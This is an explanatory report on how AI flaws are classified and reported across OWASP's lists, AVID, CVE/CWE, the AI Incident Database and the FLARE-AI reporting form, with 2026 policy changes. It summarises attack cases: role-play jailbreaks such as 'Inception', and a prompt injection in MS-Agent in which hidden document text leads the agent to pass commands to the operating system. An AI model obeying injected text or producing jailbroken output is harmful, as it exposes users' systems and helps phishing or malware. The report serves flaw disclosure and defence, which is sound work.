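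2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of security experts and checked their judgement against records of real cases. TechFeed reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes made up about 75% of the ranking and the incident data about 25%. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, so some are probably flaws that never hurt anyone.

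The weighting matters most for the top entry. Prompt injection ranks first although the records contain few cases of it, as the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* indicates. The experts may be right, because a victim may never learn that hidden text caused a data leak. But the list reflects what practitioners worry about more than what has happened most often. Misinformation ranks only seventh, although OWASP counts it among the most frequent threats in the incident data.

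OWASP classifies jailbreaks as prompt injection, so both jailbreaks in VU#667211 belong to the first entry. The main advice in the 2026 edition, as TechFeed summarises it, is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage they can then do. This is excellent advice for MS-Agent and close to what CERT/CC recommended. One drawback of combining the two problems is that this advice helps less with a jailbreak, where the harmful result is the answer itself and taking away the model's tools does not prevent it.

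The MS-Agent flaw falls under at least three entries in OWASP's LLM Top 10. The attacker gets in through prompt injection, excessive agency gives the model more power than its task needs, and improper output handling lets the model's command reach the operating system without an adequate check. The flaw also falls under OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which came out in December 2025, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agent list applies once the model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and affect other systems. OWASP recommends reading both lists because many incidents fall on the boundary between them.

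### AVID after its rebuild

AVID can hold both kinds of flaw without requiring CVE ID. In AVID's *Database*, a "report" documents one concrete occurrence with evidence, and a "vulnerability" is a failure that recurs. There are four types of report:

- **Issue:** a qualitative finding from one sample or a handful.
- **Advisory:** a qualitative finding from several incidents.
- **Measurement:** a quantitative result, with data and a metric.
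- **Detection:** a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

AVID's organisers rebuilt the database in 2026 around general-purpose AI, which includes language models, the tools for building with them, and agents. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports but no new vulnerability entries. AVID will add only reports for now, because researchers and practitioners have not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. DeepSeek and CERT/CC had shown this disagreement in their entries for the same jailbreak.

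The new reports include many jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, some of which use stories or role-play, as "Inception" does. AVID classes most of these as measurements. VU#667211 gives no success rates, so AVID would probably class it as an issue or an advisory. AVID files CVE records for agents as advisories, including one where prompt injection led to code execution in the program GPT Academic. CVE-2026-2256 would also fit as an advisory.

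AVID's own taxonomy has three domains: Security, Ethics and Performance. A second view in AVID's *Taxonomy Library* covers six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. The jailbreaks could come under Security, because someone gets around a control, or under Ethics, because of what the chatbot then writes. MS-Agent clearly belongs under Security, but its stage is harder to choose, because the stages follow a standard model of data-mining projects and none specifically covers writing the ordinary software around a model. Since the rebuild, users have also been able to sort the records by ATLAS technique, severity score or a scheme of their own.

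### Flaws that are not incidents

An entry in the AI Incident Database requires an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and neither Note describes one. CERT/CC says an attacker could use the jailbreaks to get help with phishing emails or malware, for example, but does not identify anyone who did. CISA recorded in March 2026 that a proof of concept existed for the MS-Agent flaw. This means someone had shown how to exploit the flaw, not that criminals were exploiting it.

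Either flaw could lead to an entry later, and CVE-2026-2256 could lead to several if attackers used it against different companies. The word "nearly" leaves some room for judgement, but a researcher's demonstration on a test machine puts nobody in much danger.

Jailbreaks may be more typical of AI incidents than their lack of CVE IDs suggests. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reports that content safety problems dominate real AI incidents, while vendors' disclosure policies and academic papers focus on technical flaws.

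The table below compares the placements. "Inferred" marks a placement based on a scheme's definitions rather than on a decision by the people who run it.

| Scheme | Jailbreaks (VU#667211) | MS-Agent (VU#431821) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | No ID in the Note | CVE-2026-2256, from CERT/CC |
| CWE | No label in the Note | CWE-94 from CERT/CC, CWE-77 from CISA |
| OWASP's LLM list | Prompt injection, where OWASP puts jailbreaks | Inferred: prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling |
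| OWASP's agent list | Inferred: outside its scope, if the chatbot only answers questions | Inferred: within its scope |
| AVID | Inferred: an issue or advisory | Inferred: an advisory |
| AI Incident Database | Inferred: no entry without an actual or near harm | Inferred: no entry without an actual or near harm |

Under NIST AI 100-2, the jailbreaks would be misuse and the attack on MS-Agent would be prompt injection, also by inference.

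### Counting AI flaws in the CVE list

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 to see how well the CVE Program captures AI flaws. He built an "actor-critic" system of several AI agents, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system sorted the records into three groups: those unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI", which covers attacks on AI itself. It then matched the records in the adversarial group to the classes in NIST AI 100-2.

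| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-relevant records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

So two-thirds of the AI-relevant records concerned ordinary flaws in software for AI. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024. Few records fell into some of NIST's classes, and Maugeri called for more research on those classes and more detailed reports.

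The 0.52% figure doesn't measure how common attacks on AI are, or even how many weaknesses researchers know about. The CVE list omits jailbreaks like those in VU#667211 if nobody assigns them an ID, and it omits many flaws that companies fix on their own servers. A class that is rare in the list could be rare in practice, hard to detect, or outside what the CVE Program records.

Classification errors could also have a large effect, because so few of the records concern AI. If the system wrongly marked 1% of the unrelated records as AI-relevant, it would produce about 1,260 false positives, more than half of the 2,010. The division between the two AI groups is uncertain too. MS-Agent has a traditional command-injection flaw that an attacker reaches through prompt injection, so it could reasonably go in either group.

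Other counts differ widely. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a Trend Micro figure of more than 2,100 AI-related CVE records for 2025, or 4.42% of that year's total. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) used a much narrower definition and found four in 2024 and 13 in the part of 2025 it covered. AVID's list contains dozens of 2024 CVE IDs for AI tools, so the count of four omits many of them.

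By March 2026, AVID's report numbers for the year had passed 470, but one automated scanner had produced nearly 90 of those reports by testing a single model, Kimi-K2, with one report for each type of test.

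## Proposals to join the schemes, and the FLARE-AI reporting system

Someone who discovered a jailbreak like "Inception" today might want to tell eight companies, CERT/CC and AVID, and could end up filling in ten different forms. Researchers have proposed joining the schemes to reduce this work, but that can mean three different things:

- **One taxonomy.** Every organisation would use the same categories, so a jailbreak would have the same label everywhere.
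- **One database.** Every organisation would add its records to the same collection.
- **One report.** The finder would fill in a single form, and each organisation would get a copy that it could load into its own system.

FLARE-AI offers a common report. It builds on two earlier proposals to let people report much more than security vulnerabilities.

### From vulnerabilities to flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) starts from the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which requires that someone can exploit it and that the result harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. That definition leaves out cases like the biased hiring model. Security flaws in AI can also be hard to classify. In 2019 the company Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a Vulnerability Note about it, but the flaw did not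 get a CVE ID.

Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a separate process for flaws, with its own list called Common Flaws and Exposures. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The vendor would have to state that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a system is for and where it fails. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise that the detector flags no more than one harmless file in a thousand, and disclose that it misses malware disguised in a particular way.

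Reporters need such a standard because everyone expects machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. A vendor learns little from a report that its spam filter missed one email, but much more from a report of an easy way to get emails past the filter. In a report of bias, a few bad answers may reflect only how the reporter chose the examples.

The reporter would submit the inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The vendor would check whether the samples support the claim and whether the problem is in scope. If the vendor rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the vendor's confidential data before ruling. Cattell and colleagues say that under ordinary vulnerability disclosure, a reporter whose report is rejected can only go public. The vendor would also keep the samples for each accepted flaw and rerun them on later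 versions, since changing the model can undo a fix.

Like the security policy in the SEI researchers' winter hat example, the model card helps determine whether a behaviour is a flaw, since the same behaviour can be a flaw in one system and acceptable in another. The proposal's main weakness is that the vendor writes the card. One sample scope statement says that an image model is vulnerable to small calculated changes and should not be used for sensitive applications. With that sentence on the card, the flaw in VU#425163 would be out of scope, though customers would at least have a warning. Cattell and colleagues also want a "common use" clause, which would bring a popular use into scope even if the vendor had not planned for it, but they don't specify how popular the use must be.

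Organisers tried out the process at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants received model cards and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial showed that the process can work at an event, but it is harder to say whether a company would accept a panel's ruling against its main product.

The second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), has 34 authors, including Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT. They identify three obstacles to fixing AI flaws: there is no culture of reporting them, there are few channels for reporting them, and outside researchers lack legal protection. A co-author's summary for Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward people for finding bugs, lists the remedies as standard protections for researchers, better reporting infrastructure and coordinated disclosure. It applies the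 argument to harmful outputs too, because AI flaws affect society as well as computer security. Shayne Longpre of MIT, one of the lead authors, told Stanford HAI that AI companies' infrastructure for finding and fixing flaws lagged far behind that of cybersecurity.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre then worked on FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, with a team that included McIlvenny and others from CERT/CC, Google and the organisations behind AVID and the AI Incident Database. They began by comparing 12 reporting systems, four of which belonged to AI companies and the rest to coordinators, databases and other bodies. The 12 do not include OWASP's lists or NIST AI 100-2, which makes sense because neither takes reports on single products.

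The table gives Longpre and colleagues' figures for the four schemes that take reports, with FLARE-AI for comparison. A range means the number of questions depends on earlier answers.

| Form | What people can report | Taxonomy on the form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | None | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | Impacts and harms | 15 | 53 |
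| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | AVID's domains | 6 | 13–19 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | None | 7 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | Flaws, harms, tactics and impacts | 6 | 17–30 |

A "hazard" here is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The scope given for the AI Incident Database is broader than the database's own rule, which requires actual or near harm, so its editors may reject some reports that the form allows.

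The *Vulnerability Reporting Form* of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has no taxonomy. People describe the flaw in their own words, along with the product's version and the conditions an attacker would need. CERT/CC can add a CWE label later, as it did for MS-Agent. This is easier for finders who don't know CWE, but nobody can sort incoming reports by type until a staff member has read them.

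Longpre and colleagues draw five design problems from the comparison:

1. **Finding the right form.** Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
2. **Scope and taxonomy.** Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. The forms also classify harms in ways that do not translate easily into one another.
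3. **Missing details.** Most forms ask only for the model's name. Developers also want to know the version and how the person reached the model, because Claude, for instance, is available on Anthropic's website and inside other companies' products.
4. **Sharing.** There is little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
5. **Illegal material.** Few forms explain what to do if a model produces child sexual abuse material, even though possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

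Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and seven came from CERT/CC, MITRE, AVID and the AI Incident Database. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found. They wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. In response, the team made contact details optional and added "unknown" as an answer for people who can't identify the model.

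The survey is useful for comparing what information each system asks for, but it is not an independent test of FLARE-AI, because the FLARE-AI team chose the criteria and scored its own form. FLARE-AI covers 22 categories of information, the most of any system, followed by the OECD's framework with 21. These counts do not measure whether a vendor fixes anything after reading a completed form.

### Sending a jailbreak through FLARE-AI

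Suppose the person who found "Inception" had used FLARE-AI to report it. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm? CERT/CC identified no case, so the answer is no.
2. Could someone with bad intent use it? Yes.
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material? No. A "yes" would stop the normal report and direct the person to the appropriate authorities.

FLARE-AI uses the answers to sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. "Inception" should become a vulnerability report, because an attacker could use it but no harm is known. DeepSeek might object to that label. FLARE-AI defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions that may lead to an incident, a much broader definition than CVE's. The finder can therefore report a flaw without first arguing about terms, but whoever decides on a CVE ID still has to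 settle whether the flaw meets the CVE definition.

The reporter must fill in six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time. The reporter can fill in up to 30 fields in all. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, a session number that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs, and statistics from repeated tests. VU#667211 has no such statistics.

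The flaw categories draw on OWASP's lists, where a jailbreak counts as prompt injection. Longpre and colleagues cite the November 2024 edition, which OWASP has since replaced. Anyone can update the categories because the code is open source, though older reports would then need relabelling to be comparable with newer ones.

FLARE-AI classifies harms using a taxonomy adapted from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Its broad categories include physical, psychological, economic, environmental and reputational harm, and each has narrower options. If "Inception" helped someone write phishing emails, the reporter might choose economic harm. FLARE-AI has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because a misleading answer that hardly matters to one person can be serious when millions receive it.

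The finished report is a file in JSON, a text format that gives every piece of information a label software can read. A second version, JSON-LD, can also link the name of a model to its version and developer. Tools can convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC and others use, so staff do not have to copy the answers by hand.

Labels in a well-structured file can still be questionable. In the example in the paper by Longpre and colleagues, a researcher extracted part of the internal parameters of OpenAI models, and the field for whether real-world harm has occurred is marked "true". That label is defensible because OpenAI did lose control of confidential information, but the researcher found the flaw through testing, and an editor at the AI Incident Database might well disagree.

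In the last step, the reporter downloads the file and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI preselects recipients that match the report. For "Inception", these would include the developers of the affected chatbots. Preselection could have helped in 2025, when CERT/CC notified X 33 days after it had notified the first five companies.

The reporter can also select CERT/CC, which receives the file through VINCE. McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that someone who spots a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors share it. Staff at CERT/CC and AISIRT can check, and can then issue a CVE ID or a Note. FLARE-AI saves the reporter from filling in more forms, but it doesn't do this work, and CERT/CC still has to establish that the flaw is real and persuade vendors to answer.

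### Limits of a common report

Only part of the delivery system worked at launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demo on 1 July that could send reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). For other organisations, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients, which saved the finder some research, but the finder still had to send the report.

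No one had measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster handling or more repairs. Early user tests with security researchers uncovered confusing terms and missing options, but could not show whether people would use the finished system. Longpre and colleagues list FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates as a question for future research.

Researchers consulted about FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts, could flood the system. CERT/CC already lacks the time for some valid reports. If one click sends a duplicate to a dozen organisations, each has to spot it. The researchers suggested detecting duplicates with software that compares the meaning of reports rather than their exact wording.

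A collection of unrepaired flaws could also attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and say that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. However, their technical appendix describes ways for recipients to retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which seems to require someone to store them. Even without a central store, every additional recipient has a copy that could leak. Someone who finds a serious flaw might do better to report it to CERT/CC and the affected vendors first, and to public databases after the deadline.

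FLARE-AI also does little to reduce the legal risk to researchers. It accepts anonymous reports, but it can't stop a company from suing. Protection from lawsuits would require companies or legislators to adopt the measures proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

The taxonomies also remain separate, and automatic conversion between them can produce errors. A converter might map OWASP's "prompt injection" to CWE-1427, the CWE entry for prompt injection. This would probably be a mistake for "Inception", because CWE-1427 fits jailbreaks less well than OWASP's category does. Someone who understands both schemes has to write the conversion rules, and a person will still have to read some of the reports.

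### The case for separate schemes

Cattell and colleagues are more hopeful about a single taxonomy, and they have a precedent in CWE. It followed in the mid-2000s, after the CVE list began in 1999, and drew on several earlier efforts, including OWASP's original Top 10. AI researchers could perhaps combine their competing lists in the same way.

The precedent is encouraging for a taxonomy of causes, which CWE provides, but less so for one that combines causes with attackers' methods and harms to people. The MS-Agent flaw shows why one label is not enough. A developer needs to know that the command filter is inadequate, a defender needs to know that the attack can start in a document, and a manager may only need to know that the agent has too much power. CWE, ATLAS and OWASP each meet one of these needs. Even a mature shared taxonomy doesn't guarantee agreement, since CERT/CC and CISA chose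 different CWE entries for this flaw.

A more practical problem with a single database is that it would need different access rules for different records. CERT/CC keeps a report private while vendors work on it, and the AI Incident Database exists to make events public. A single database would also need staff who could judge both software bugs and cases of discrimination, so its organisers would have to rebuild much of the present division of labour inside it.

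When separate schemes have no shared reference, it can be hard to tell whether an AVID report and a CERT/CC case concern the same jailbreak, so people may count it twice or fail to connect the evidence. FLARE-AI could reduce this problem without merging the schemes, because the example report has its own identifier. If every recipient kept that identifier, they could match their records and still classify them differently.

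### Official changes in 2026

US agencies have focused on the growing number of software vulnerabilities that AI tools find. CISA said in April that AI companies would play a bigger role in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If more of them became CVE Numbering Authorities, they could assign IDs for flaws in their own products, as OpenAI already does. This would probably add records on agents and developer tools. It would add few on jailbreaks if the new authorities copied OpenAI's policy, which excludes jailbreaks.

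An executive order of 2 June called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to Steptoe's summary, it is to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and prioritise repairs. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The announcement describes using AI to protect software and networks but does not mention flaws in AI models. An unsafe command filter like the one in MS-Agent would therefore fit Gold Eagle's purpose, but a chatbot that gives forbidden answers probably would not.

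In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced software for Gold Eagle that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. Removing duplicates would also be useful for AI flaws if the government extended the service to them.

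A month later CISA moved to its own platform, VINCE-NT. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA had used CERT/CC's VINCE since 2020. In VINCE-NT, a vendor is now a "supplier" and a product is a "component". Software can easily translate these terms, but the two organisations no longer share a reporting channel. CERT/CC still accepts reports through the old VINCE, while anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use VINCE-NT since 17 November. A FLARE-AI report that reaches CERT/CC through VINCE may therefore need a separate route to CISA.

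NIST is also considering changes to the National Vulnerability Database, and in August it asked for ideas on modernising it. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which proposes four structural changes to the wider CVE system because they think AI-driven threats are outpacing the usual ways of managing vulnerabilities.
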